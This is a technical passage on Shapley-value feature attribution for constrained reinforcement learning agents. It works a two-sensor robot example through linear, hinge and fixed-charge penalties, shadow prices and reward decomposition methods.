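| Constraint cost K | 20 | 12 | 16 | 8 |

The distance reading makes the robot move more cautiously, which lowers the cost by 8 and the return by 2, whether or not the robot also has the goal direction. The goal direction raises the return by 8. It also lowers the cost by 4, because the robot spends less time among obstacles. The cost budget d is 10, and the robot stays within it only when it has both features. The penalty weight λ is 0.5.

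There are at least five ways to combine the two rows.

- Linear penalty: v(C) = R(C) − λK(C).
- Linear penalty net of budget: v(C) = R(C) − λ[K(C) − d].
- Hinge penalty: v(C) = R(C) − λ max(0, K(C) − d).
- Fixed charge: v(C) = R(C) − F if K(C) is above d, and R(C) otherwise.
- Constrained optimum: v(C) is the highest return of any policy that sees only the features in C and has a constraint cost of at most d.

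The linear forms come from the Lagrangian methods described earlier. They suit limits on expected cost, which about half of the algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' survey address. The hinge comes from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), who penalize only the cost above the budget in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add a squared hinge to a linear penalty, which speeds up the return to safety after a violation. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes fixed charges in bridge maintenance, where planners subtract a set amount whenever spending exceeds the annual budget. It warns that the learned policy can still overspend if the charge isn't tuned carefully. The constrained optimum is the solution to the constrained agent's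 original problem, recomputed for every coalition.

With a fixed charge of 5, the first four forms give these values. The last two columns show how much the distance feature adds when it joins the empty coalition and when it joins the direction feature.

| Form | Neither | Distance | Direction | Both | Distance adds to nothing | Distance adds to direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
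| Linear, net of budget | 5 | 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Hinge | 5 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed charge | 5 | 3 | 13 | 16 | −2 | 3 |

### Where the budget cancels

The two linear rows differ by 5 throughout. This is λd, the constant that appears when the net form is multiplied out, and it is the same for every coalition, including the empty one. A marginal contribution subtracts one coalition's value from another's, so the constant disappears:

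[R(C ∪ {i}) − λK(C ∪ {i}) + λd] − [R(C) − λK(C) + λd] = [R(C ∪ {i}) − R(C)] − λ[K(C ∪ {i}) − K(C)].

The two linear games therefore give every feature the same attribution and differ only in their baseline. If the engineer raises the budget from 10 to 15 but keeps the policy and λ fixed, no attribution changes. The budget can still affect attributions indirectly, because many training methods use it to set λ.

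Training algorithms rely on the same cancellation. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the budget in its objective but leaves it out of the value functions used to compare actions, because the budget is a constant that no action can change.

The cancellation also means that a linear penalty needs no rule for how much budget is left at the state being explained. A hinge or a fixed charge does need one, because an outcome game can start from any state, whereas the budget covers a whole run. Halfway through a run, the robot has already incurred some cost, so comparing its future cost with the full budget of 10 would be too lenient.

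But the linear forms give credit for unused budget, which some engineers will not want. With both features, the robot's cost is 2 below the limit, and the net form turns this into a bonus of 1, for a value of 17 on a return of 16. The hinge gives no bonus. The bonus makes sense if the cost counts injuries, since fewer is better even below the limit, but not if it counts battery charge that the robot replaces for free every night.

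A compromise is to cap the bonus. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the hinge with a function of x, the cost minus the budget. The function equals x when x ≥ 0 and α(eˣ − 1) when x is negative, so it never drops below −α. With α = 1, the fully informed robot's value is 16 − 0.5(e⁻² − 1), or about 16.43, between the hinge's 16 and the linear form's 17. In training, the function is meant to encourage a safety margin without making the agent too cautious.

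### How a hinge makes features interact

Two features interact if the contribution of one depends on whether the other is present. A simple measure is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

The interaction is 16 − 8 − 18 + 10 = 0 for the return and 8 − 12 − 16 + 20 = 0 for the cost. It is therefore also zero for any weighted sum of R and K, so neither linear game has an interaction. For the hinge, it is 16 − 7 − 15 + 5 = −1.

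This interaction comes entirely from the budget. The distance feature always removes 8 units of cost. If no other feature is known, the cost falls from 20 to 12, and all 8 units are above the budget. If the direction is already known, the cost falls from 16 to 8, and only 6 of the 8 units are above the budget. The feature also lowers the return by 2 units in both cases, so its contribution is 4 − 2 = 2 in the first case and 3 − 2 = 1 in the second.

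More generally, suppose the effects of two features on return and cost are additive. If both features lower the cost, a hinge can only make them partial substitutes, because the second one added has less excess to remove. If one raises the cost and the other lowers it, the hinge can only make them complements, because the protective feature is worth more once the risky one has used up the budget. If every coalition is on the same side of the budget, the features don't interact.

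With a fixed charge instead, the interaction is 16 − 3 − 13 + 5 = +5, the full size of the charge. The distance feature on its own lowers the cost from 20 to 12, which is not enough to avoid the charge, so the game's value reflects only the lost return. Added to the direction feature, it brings the robot under the limit and avoids the charge of 5. The same two sensors are therefore partial substitutes under the hinge and strong complements under the fixed charge. An engineer who found either result in a combined game could easily look for the cause in the sensors, when it lies in the form of the penalty.

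### Coalitions with no permitted policy

The constrained optimum is often undefined, although it looks like the most faithful of the five because it uses the engineer's actual problem and needs no penalty weight. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) notes that the standard theorem guaranteeing an optimal policy assumes at least one policy meets the limit. That assumption is mild for an agent with all its sensors, because nobody would knowingly set a limit it couldn't meet. But the Shapley formula also needs a value for the agent that sees nothing, and that agent may have no policy that meets the limit.

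Suppose the costs in the table are the lowest that each coalition can reach. The robot's cost is then at least 20 with no features, 12 with distance only, and 16 with direction only. All three exceed the budget of 10, so no permitted policy exists for these coalitions. The maximum over an empty set is usually defined as minus infinity, so both the empty coalition and the coalition with distance only have that value. The contribution of distance to the empty coalition is the difference between these two values, which is undefined, so the attribution is undefined too.

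Replacing infinity with a large number M does not make the attributions useful. If the full coalition has value V and the other three have value −M, each feature adds nothing when it comes first and V + M when it comes second, so its share is (V + M)/2. Both features get the same share regardless of their roles, and its size depends mostly on the analyst's arbitrary choice of M. Raising the budget to 20 would give every coalition a finite value, but the attributions would then apply to a more lenient task than the robot's.

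The difficulty disappears if the robot can safely stand still, because every coalition then has a permitted policy. The analyst still has to train a new agent for each coalition, with the drawbacks of retraining described earlier.

Some penalties used in training fail at the same point. Interior-point Policy Optimization, one of the methods that Belouadah and colleagues review, adds a multiple of log(d − K) to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, which keeps a safe policy safe. But the logarithm is undefined for a cost of 12, 16 or 20. The hinge and linear forms are finite whenever R and K are.

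### What λ means, and for whom

If λ comes from training, it is tempting to treat it as the correct exchange rate between cost and return. For an agent that has solved its constrained problem, it does have a precise meaning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the best multiplier λ* a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable return would rise if the designer relaxed the budget. It also obeys a rule called complementary slackness:

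λ* · (J_c(π*) − d) = 0,

where π* is the best policy within the budget. One of the two factors must be zero. If the best policy leaves some budget unused, more budget would not help it, so the price is zero. If the price is positive, the policy must use the budget exactly. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) compares the multiplier to a force, which a constraint cannot exert on a solution that is not touching it.

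The two-sensor robot's policy in the table has a cost of 8, which is below its budget of 10. If this policy were optimal, λ* would be zero by complementary slackness, and removing the budget would not raise the return. But a robot with both features can ignore the distance reading and act like the direction-only robot, which has a return of 18. The robot could therefore get a higher return without the budget, so the policy in the table is too cautious to be optimal within a budget of 10.

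The robot does better if it tosses a weighted coin before each run and ignores the distance reading with probability 1/4. Its return is then 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 18 = 16.5, and its cost is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10, exactly the budget. This is the highest return within the budget if the robot can choose only among the four policies in the table and mixtures of them. Moving from the cautious policy to the direction-only policy adds 2 units of return and 8 units of cost, so the shadow price is 2/8 = 0.25.

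At that shadow price, the linear penalty net of budget is worth 16 + 0.5 = 16.5 for the cautious policy and 18 − 1.5 = 16.5 for the direction-only policy, which is also the best return within the budget. These values match because, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves, the constrained problem and the problem of finding the best multiplier have the same optimal value if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. The example's λ of 0.5 is a penalty rate that someone chose, not the shadow price of a budget of 10, and at that rate the cautious policy beats the other three.

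#### The price for an agent with hidden features

With λ set to the shadow price of 0.25, the four values in the linear game are 5, 5, 14 and 14. The distance feature adds nothing to the value of either coalition it can join, because the 8 units of cost it saves exactly offset the 2 units of return it loses (0.25 × 8 = 2). Yet every coalition without it exceeds the budget.

The shadow price correctly measures what a fully informed robot would gain from slightly more budget, but it doesn't measure the effect of hiding a feature. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that a multiplier predicts the effect of a change only if the change is small. Hiding the distance feature adds 8 units of cost, nearly the whole budget, and changes which policies are possible. If the lowest cost for a direction-only robot is 16, and engineers tried to train one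 under a budget of 10, every update would raise λ by at least six times the step size. λ would never converge, because no value of λ could bring the cost down to 10.

Giving each coalition its own λ would not solve the problem, even where such weights exist. Adding a feature to a coalition would then change the value partly because the robot had more information and partly because the weight on cost had changed, and the attribution would mix the two effects. Using a single λ for all coalitions at least keeps the units constant. The choice of λ is a judgement about how bad the cost is, and the engineer should state it as one.

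The last λ of a training run may not be the shadow price. Belouadah and colleagues describe how the multiplier lags behind the policy, staying too small while the agent is unsafe and then growing too large. Training can oscillate around the limit, so the final λ partly depends on when training stopped.

The hinge weight can be less precise, at least for training. Zhang and colleagues prove that a hinge-penalised policy update has the same solutions as the constrained one if the weight is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. In the example, any hinge weight above 0.25 makes the 16.5 mixture the best choice. At exactly 0.25, some mixtures that break the budget do equally well, so the weight should be strictly larger. A linear penalty of 0.5 instead selects the cautious policy, which leaves part of the budget unused.

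This tolerance is a drawback for attribution. If the returns and costs in the table stay the same but the hinge weight rises from 0.5 to 3, the values become −20, 2, 0 and 16. Distance now adds 22 to the empty coalition and 16 to direction, while direction adds 20 to the empty coalition and 14 to distance, so distance replaces direction as the more valuable feature. Yet both weights are large enough to give the same optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues found that training was stable over a wide range of weights, so successful training gives an analyst little reason to prefer one weight to another.

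### Several constraints

With m constraint costs K₁, …, K_m, each with its own budget and weight, the linear and hinge forms become sums:

v(C) = R(C) − Σ λ_k K_k(C)

v(C) = R(C) − Σ λ_k max(0, K_k(C) − d_k).

*CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a network of facts, uses the linear sum with separate weights for the links it explores, the steps it takes and the text it processes. Under standard conditions, each weight equals the gain in accuracy from raising the corresponding limit by one unit. Zhang and colleagues add up hinge penalties and test the method on a navigation task with separate limits for entering hazard zones and hitting pillars.

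The forms differ in whether unused budget on one constraint can offset a violation of another. Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 each for collisions and noise, a weight of 0.5 on each, and costs of 14 and 6, respectively. The linear penalty net of budget is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, so the low noise cancels the extra collisions. Separate hinges give a penalty of 2 for the collisions and 0 for the noise. A single hinge on the total cost of 20 against a total budget of 20 would give no penalty, so the analyst has to apply the hinge to each constraint before adding to prevent this offsetting.

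Fixed penalties need a similar decision, since a single penalty for any violation treats a robot that breaks three limits the same as a robot that breaks one. Extra constraints also make the constrained optimum more likely to be undefined, because a coalition has no value if it can't meet one of the budgets, even if it easily meets all the others.

### Charging the average or averaging the charge

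All the forms so far apply a penalty to K(C), which is already an average over runs. One can instead penalise each run based on its own cost and then average. The two orders give the same result for a linear penalty but can give different results for a hinge or a fixed charge.

Suppose the fully informed robot's cost of 8 is an average over runs, 60% with a cost of 0 and 40% with a cost of 20. The average is under the budget, so applying the hinge to the average gives no penalty, and the robot's value is 16. If the hinge is applied to each run instead, every run with a cost of 20 is 10 over the budget and gets a penalty of 5 at λ = 0.5. The average penalty is then 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the value is 14. If every run had a cost of 8, both methods would give a value of 16.

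Applying a hinge penalty to each run and then averaging never gives a smaller penalty than applying it to the average cost. With a fixed charge, the result can be larger or smaller. Suppose the distance-only robot's average cost of 12 comes from 60% of runs with cost 0 and 40% with cost 30. A fixed charge of 5 applied to the average cost gives a penalty of 5, while applying it to each run with cost 30 gives an average penalty of 2, because only 40% of runs are penalized.

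The table of R and K is then not enough to build the combined game, because K(C) does not show how costs vary across runs. The analyst has to record the cost of every simulated run for every coalition. A coalition's value is then the average, over its runs, of the reward minus the penalty.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, train agents with penalties of this kind. Their main version penalizes only runs that exceed the budget, and the penalty is λ times the run's whole cost, including the part below the budget. With λ = 0.5 and a budget of 10, the penalty is 0 for a run with cost 10 and 5.5 for a run with cost 11. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this jump is hard for a learned value function to approximate, but describes the penalty as more principled than an arbitrary one because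 it grows with the actual cost.

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows that the same λ can be strict under one form of penalty and lenient under another. An agent chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and two risky routes, each with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. The budget is 4. Under a linear penalty, the safe route is better only when λ exceeds 2.5, because the penalty applies to that route too. Under their penalty, λ need only exceed 1. A hinge penalty on each run would need a λ above 5, since a risky route is only 1 unit over the budget. A reader therefore learns very little from "λ = 2" without knowing the form of the penalty.

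#### Evidence from training

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran a large comparison of penalties on individual runs. They trained language models to complete tasks within a budget of steps, text or calls to other software, so the penalties were for resource use, not harm. One of their rewards penalizes resource use from the first action, and another penalizes only use beyond the budget. Both subtract half the value of a solved task for each full budget of penalized use, up to a cap.

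For each method, they measured the percentage of tasks solved without overspending, then averaged how far it fell below the best method at each budget. The average shortfall was 3.75 points for the penalty on all spending and 14.01 for the penalty on overspending alone, the worst of the ten methods they ranked. The second penalty probably did badly because it was too weak. It never took away more than half the value of a solved task, so a model always earned more by overspending and succeeding than by failing within the budget. A reward of −1 for any overspending had a shortfall of 6.00, but it generally produced the models that stayed within budget most often. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

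#### Limits on bad runs

Instead of limiting average cost, some designers use a chance constraint, which requires the probability that a run exceeds the budget to be at most some δ, such as 5%. The robot that incurs a cost of 20 in 40% of its runs would fail this constraint, although its average cost of 8 is acceptable. Lamb and colleagues chose this kind of constraint for two of their methods because a limit on expected cost can hide frequent violations. The corresponding penalty is a fixed amount for each run that exceeds the budget. The expected penalty is that amount times the probability of a violation, so a coalition's value would be R(C) minus that product.

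Tail-risk measures account for how bad the worst runs are, which a chance constraint ignores. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average cost of a chosen fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. For the same robot, 40% of runs cost 20 and the rest cost nothing, so the worst half of runs has an average cost of 16. A hinge penalty on this average would be (16 − 10) × 0.5 = 3. Each of these measures gives every coalition a number, so the Shapley formula applies to all of them.

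Stricter limits on cost can lower the return. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an unconstrained agent has an expected return of 25 and a cost of 25. With a limit of 15 on the average cost, the best return is 15. Applying the same limit to the worst half of runs reduces the return to 12.07, and applying it to the worst tenth reduces it to 9.40. Most of this further loss disappears if the agent can take more risk when the cost it has already incurred is low and less when it is high, which raises the returns to 14.40 and 13.93. But the running total of cost is then one of the agent's inputs, so the analyst has to decide whether to treat it as another state feature with its own share of the attribution.

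## Linearity: separating the reward share from the cost share

With a linear penalty, each feature's combined attribution is its share of the return minus the penalty weight times its share of the constraint cost. The linearity axiom guarantees this for any penalty weight, provided that the same policy produced both the return and the cost. An engineer therefore never has to run the Shapley calculation on the combined game, and the two separate shares are more informative than the total.

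### Splitting the combined attribution

Beechey and colleagues state the axiom for any two games u and v with the same players and any two numbers α and β:

φ_i(αu + βv) = αφ_i(u) + βφ_i(v).

Putting the reward game R in place of u, the cost game K in place of v, and setting α = 1 and β = −λ gives

φ_i(R − λK) = φ_i(R) − λφ_i(K).

The same result follows from the Shapley formula alone. As the earlier calculation with the budget showed, a feature's marginal contribution in the combined game is its contribution to the return minus λ times its contribution to the cost. The formula weights each marginal contribution by w(C) and sums them. Since w(C) depends only on the number of features in C and in total, it is the same in all three games, and the sum is φ_i(R) − λφ_i(K).

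In the two-sensor example, the order in which the features join does not affect how much each one changes the return or the cost, so those changes are its shares.

| Feature | Share of return | Share of cost | Combined attribution at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −2 | −8 | −2 − 0.5 × (−8) = 2 |
| Direction | 8 | −4 | 8 − 0.5 × (−4) = 10 |

A feature with a negative cost share prevents cost, and the minus sign in front of λ turns this into credit. The distance reading's combined attribution of 2 consists of a loss of 2 in return and a credit of 4 for preventing 8 units of cost. A sensor that raised the return by 2 and had no effect on cost would also have a combined attribution of 2, but removing it would not make the robot less safe.

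With m constraint costs, each feature has m + 1 shares, and its combined attribution is φ_i(R) − Σ λ_k φ_i(K_k). Beechey and colleagues note that when a model has several outputs, analysts can calculate Shapley values for each one independently. The same is true of a vector-valued game with entries R(C) and K(C).

Linearity also lets us split a feature's share by time step. An expected return is a discounted sum of the expected rewards at each step, so a feature's share of the return is the same discounted sum of its shares of those rewards. An engineer can use this to see whether a sensor prevents cost early or late in a run. Averages split in the same way. For ordinary prediction models, Beechey and colleagues point out that a feature's share of the average error is the average of its shares of the error in individual cases. Similarly, if the robot can start from ten equally likely places,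 its distance reading's cost share of −8 is an average of ten shares, and most of it may come from the two or three places closest to obstacles.

### Changing the penalty weight

If the policy stays the same, so do R and K, and each combined attribution is a straight line in λ:

distance: −2 + 8λ

direction: 8 + 4λ.

The engineer can therefore recompute the attributions for any weight without simulating the robot again.

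| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −2 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| Direction | 8 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 20 |

The direction reading ranks higher at weights below 2.5, and the distance reading ranks higher above that. The robot behaves identically in every column, so a ranking of its sensors by combined attribution depends partly on how bad the engineer considers the cost.

A feature's combined attribution can change sign as λ varies only if its reward and cost shares have the same sign. The direction reading raises return and prevents cost, so its combined attribution is positive at every weight. A feature that lowers return and causes cost would always have a negative one. When the shares have the same sign, the combined attribution crosses zero at λ = φ_i(R)/φ_i(K), which is −2/−8 = 0.25 for the distance reading. A sensor that lets a car drive closer to traffic may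 have positive shares of both return and collisions, so its combined attribution would be positive below the ratio and negative above it. An engineer who doesn't want to defend a particular λ can report this ratio instead.

All this applies only when λ changes in the analysis. Training with a different λ usually produces a different policy, which has its own R and K.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya et al., 2026) applies the same property to 95 football matches from Japan's J1 League. It values a player's action as a weighted sum of the expected totals of several tactical quantities, so a coach can change the weights afterwards and see the new values. The paper estimates these totals from what players actually did, so new weights show what the observed play is worth under different priorities, but not how a team with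 those priorities would have played. The method divides value among tactical quantities, not among state features.

#### Two critics or one

The split also works for prediction games. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many safe agents learn two critics, which estimate future reward and future cost. The prediction game averages a critic's estimates over the states that match the known features, and averaging preserves weighted sums. An analyst can therefore apply SHAP to each critic and combine the results for any λ. For a very safe agent, as the Tic-Tac-Toe example suggested, the cost critic's attributions may all be close to zero.

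*SafeRL-Lite* has an option that subtracts λ from the reward for each constraint violated at each step. This penalty is linear in the number of violations, so an exact split between reward and penalty exists, but the library's SHAP values describe only the net figure. In its test, an agent balances a pole on a cart whose speed should stay at or below 0.5. The reported mean SHAP values are 0.416 for the pole's angle, 0.312 for the pole's velocity, 0.192 for the cart's velocity and 0.065 for the cart's position. The constraint applies to the cart's velocity, but the 0.192 alone doesn't show how much comes from the speed penalty and how much from balancing the pole, since many combinations of the two would give the same number.

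### Penalties that need a game of their own

A hinge penalty depends on the excess cost, H(C) = max(0, K(C) − d), which is not a weighted sum of R and K. Linearity still separates return from penalty, since φ_i(R − λH) = φ_i(R) − λφ_i(H), and the attribution is still a straight line in λ. But the analyst has to calculate φ_i(H) from the excess itself. With a budget of 10, the excess is 10 with neither feature, 2 with distance only, 6 with direction only and 0 with both. The shares of the excess are

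distance: ½(2 − 10) + ½(0 − 6) = −7

direction: ½(6 − 10) + ½(0 − 2) = −3.

The distance reading gets credit for preventing 7/3 times as much excess as the direction reading, compared with twice as much cost under the linear form.

A fixed charge splits the credit equally between the two features. Every coalition except the full one exceeds the budget and incurs the charge of 5, so a feature removes the charge only when it joins second. Each feature's share is therefore −2.5, even though the distance reading prevents twice as much cost as the other feature.

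The table below compares the forms. It includes the capped bonus, which rewards unused budget only up to a limit.

| Form of penalty | Penalty share of distance | Penalty share of direction | Combined, distance | Combined, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with or without the budget subtracted | −4 | −2 | 2 | 10 |
| Capped bonus | −3.72 | −1.72 | 1.72 | 9.72 |
| Hinge | −3.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
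| Fixed charge of 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Every penalty except the fixed charge uses λ = 0.5, and the return shares are −2 and 8 in every row. The constrained optimum has no row because it can be undefined for some coalitions.

Direction's share is larger by exactly 8 in the first three rows. In any game with two features, their shares differ by v({1}) − v({2}), where v({1}) and v({2}) are what each feature is worth alone. With either sensor alone, the robot is over budget, where the linear, capped and hinge penalties all rise at the same rate. The penalties differ only in how they treat the 2 units of unused budget when both features are present, and the Shapley formula divides that difference equally between the features.

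The hinge shares can't be calculated from the cost shares alone. Suppose a second robot has a cost of 20 with neither feature, 8 with distance only, 12 with direction only and 8 with both. Its cost shares are also −8 and −4, but its excess is 10, 0, 2 and 0, so its hinge shares are −6 and −4. An engineer who may later want a different penalty should therefore keep K(C) for every coalition, or the cost of every run if the penalty applies to individual runs. The shares for the new penalty can then be calculated from these records.

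Changing the budget also changes the hinge shares, and raising it can increase or decrease the ratio between them. For the original robot, the hinge shares of the distance and direction readings are −8 and −4 with a budget of 8, the same as the linear cost shares, because no coalition has any budget left over. With a budget of 12 they are −6 and −2, so the distance reading gets three times as much credit as the direction reading. With a budget of 16 they are −2 and −2.

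### When each objective gets its own policy

The split can fail if the agent chooses a new policy for each objective. Suppose a robot with one sensor can choose between a bold policy, with a return of 10 and a cost of 20, and a careful policy, with a return of 4 and a cost of 0. Without the sensor, the robot can only stand still, and its return and cost are both 0. Because the sensor is the only feature, its Shapley share is the value with the sensor minus the value without it.

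At λ = 0.5, the bold policy has a combined value of 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 and the careful one has a combined value of 4, so the sensor's share of the best combined value is 4. If an analyst instead optimizes return and cost separately, the highest return is 10, from the bold policy, and the lowest cost is 0, from the careful one. Combining these gives 10 − 0.5 × 0 = 10, but no available policy has both a return of 10 and a cost of 0.

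In general,

max [J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)] ≤ max J_r(π) − λ min J_c(π),

where each maximum and minimum covers all the policies available to a coalition. The two sides are equal only if some policy has both the highest return and the lowest cost. The gap usually differs between coalitions, and any such difference enters the attributions.

A correct split still exists at any given weight. The analyst finds the policy with the best combined value for each coalition, then records that policy's return and cost. At λ = 0.5, the sensor's share is 4 for return and 0 for cost, and 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 4, as required.

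However, these shares may not be valid at another weight. At λ = 0.2 the bold policy is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and replaces the careful one, whereas the old shares would give 4. The sensor's combined attribution is 10 − 20λ for weights up to 0.3 and 4 above that, so its graph bends where the best policy changes. At exactly 0.3 the two policies tie, and the split is ambiguous because the total of 4 can be either a return of 10 minus a penalty of 6, or a return of 4 with no penalty.

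SVERL's outcome game avoids the problem because it averages a fixed policy instead of choosing a new one for each coalition. The problem arises if engineers retrain the agent for each subset of features, or retrain it for each new λ and assume the old shares still apply.

#### An old objection to adding games

Shapley's axiom requires a player's value in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the player's values in each. In 1957, a few years after Shapley's paper, game theorists objected that people would not, in general, play the sum as if it were two separate games.

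One of the critics' examples has three players. In one game players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together, and in the other players 1 and 2 can. The Shapley shares are 0, ½ and ½ in the first game and ½, ½ and 0 in the second, so the shares in the sum are ½, 1 and ½. Players 1 and 3 have no reason to team up in either game alone, but they do in the sum, because player 2 earns nothing without one of them. The three might reasonably agree to split the total of 2 equally, for ⅔ each. The critics admitted that they would still use the Shapley value if asked to arbitrate such a game, because they had no explicit alternative.

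The objection does not apply to a fixed policy, because features do not bargain and a coalition's return and cost come from the same simulated runs. The robot takes the same actions whether the analyst later looks at its return, its cost or a weighted sum of them. The objection does apply to the robot with bold and careful policies, because it uses one policy to maximise return, the other to minimise cost, and whichever scores better when both count.

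The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming additivity. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace that axiom with the requirement that no group of players can increase its total payoff by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by making itself worth less. Together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, this requirement uniquely determines the Shapley value. The attribution still splits into return and cost because the Shapley formula is linear.

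#### Two policies or two signals

Beechey and colleagues' linearity axiom for the outcome game covers two policies and one reward signal, so a feature's share of a weighted sum of the policies' returns is the same weighted sum of its shares of the individual returns. Separating reward from cost instead requires one policy and two signals, reward and cost. Both are cases of the general linearity axiom, so the separation needs no new proof.

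Both uses of linearity apply to the robot that ignores its distance reading in a quarter of its runs. In those runs, distance has a share of zero in both return and cost, and we assume that the other shares stay the same. Linearity over policies then gives distance a return share of ¾ × (−2) = −1.5 and a cost share of ¾ × (−8) = −6, while direction keeps its shares of 8 and −4. Linearity over signals combines the return and cost shares at λ = 0.5 into 1.5 for distance and 10 for direction.

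The robot must toss its coin once, before each run, for its return to be the weighted average of the two policies' returns. If it tossed a new coin at every step, it could reach states that neither policy reaches alone, and its return might differ from that average. For its action probabilities to be the weighted average, it must instead toss a new coin at every step, so Beechey and colleagues state the behaviour game's linearity axiom for an agent that picks between two policies at each decision.

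### Reward decomposition

Researchers separated rewards by type before they applied Shapley values to reinforcement learning. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each reward signal to a separate subagent, which estimates Q-values for that signal alone. A central arbitrator then takes the action with the highest total Q-value. The overall policy is optimal if the subagents learn with Sarsa, which evaluates the actions the whole agent takes, but suboptimal if they use ordinary Q-learning, which evaluates actions as if every later action will be the best one for that subagent's signal.

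Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned the idea into a method of explanation. If a racing car swerves, its Q-value alone does not show whether the car was heading for the goal or avoiding a crash. They therefore split the reward into meaningful types and write

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c is the expected return from rewards of type c. To compare two actions, they subtract one action's components from the other's. If there are many types, they show only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, along with the disadvantages that make every member of that set necessary.

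Their learning rule, drQ, finds the next action with the highest total over all types and uses that action to update every component. They prove that when drQ stores a separate value for each state and action, the components converge to their true values under the optimal policy. An earlier method, HRA, instead updates each component as if the next action were the best one for that component alone. This is the same mistake as adding a return of 10 to a cost of 0 in the example above. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA generally overestimates Q-values and that its policy can be arbitrarily bad, however long it trains.

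In the grid world, where cliffs, gold and treasure lie in different cells, the HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, but the gold component still included the value of collecting gold later, so walking into the wall had a higher total value than taking the treasure. In a moon-landing game, the drQ agents landed safely, but the HRA agents learned to crash because each penalty component assigned a higher value to ending the run quickly.

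Separate components also exposed errors that a total would have hidden. In the moon-landing game, some HRA components predicted large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. Engineers could run the same check on a cost critic, since a negative prediction must be wrong if costs are never negative. The components also showed that the drQ lander chose its actions almost entirely for shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, and hardly at all for the actual rewards for landing and crashing.

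Components can add up correctly and still describe the wrong policy. In the strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues, the agent wrongly expected heavy losses from hitting its own side because Sarsa's estimates included future random attacks on friendly units, which the agent sometimes made during training to explore. The agent stopped making random attacks after training, but the estimates still included them. An analyst who splits return from cost has to measure both under the policy the agent will use in practice.

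#### What people learn from the components

Anderson and colleagues asked participants to predict the agent's move at each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, participants saw the actual move and, depending on their randomly assigned group, the reward bars, the input maps, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent worked, and researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric. Participants who saw the bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = .012). The corresponding effect of the maps was weaker (p = .086).

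The explanations did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do. At three of the 14 decisions, the group shown both bars and maps had the lowest accuracy and the group shown neither had the highest. The group shown both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A table of return and cost shares for every feature has at least twice as many numbers as a table of combined attributions, so it could overload readers in the same way.

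In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can identify an agent's priorities. They trained highway-driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane, and Pacman agents with different preferences for pills and ghosts. In both studies, reward bars helped participants work out what each agent preferred, and helped more than showing a selection of the agent's most important moments.

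But Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so the bars may have overstated what the agents would actually obtain. Their participants had to judge only which rewards mattered most, and inaccurate bars can still show that. An engineer needs accurate numbers to know how much cost a sensor prevents. In the highway study, the bars also covered only the three positive rewards, not the penalty for crashing.

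#### Combining components with features

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward decomposition as a choice the designer makes before training, and add that its explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them. The outcome game does not require decomposing the reward in advance, because an analyst can take a trained agent, simulate each coalition policy and record reward and cost separately, even if the agent learned from a single merged signal.

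*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also splits the rewards of trained agents. It uses language models to answer an engineer's questions about an agent that controls pumps to keep water tanks at set levels. One model rewrites the reward code to return each component separately, and a simulation then estimates how much of each component the agent will collect, and when. For questions about inputs, it uses DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, to divide the agent's chosen action among the state features.

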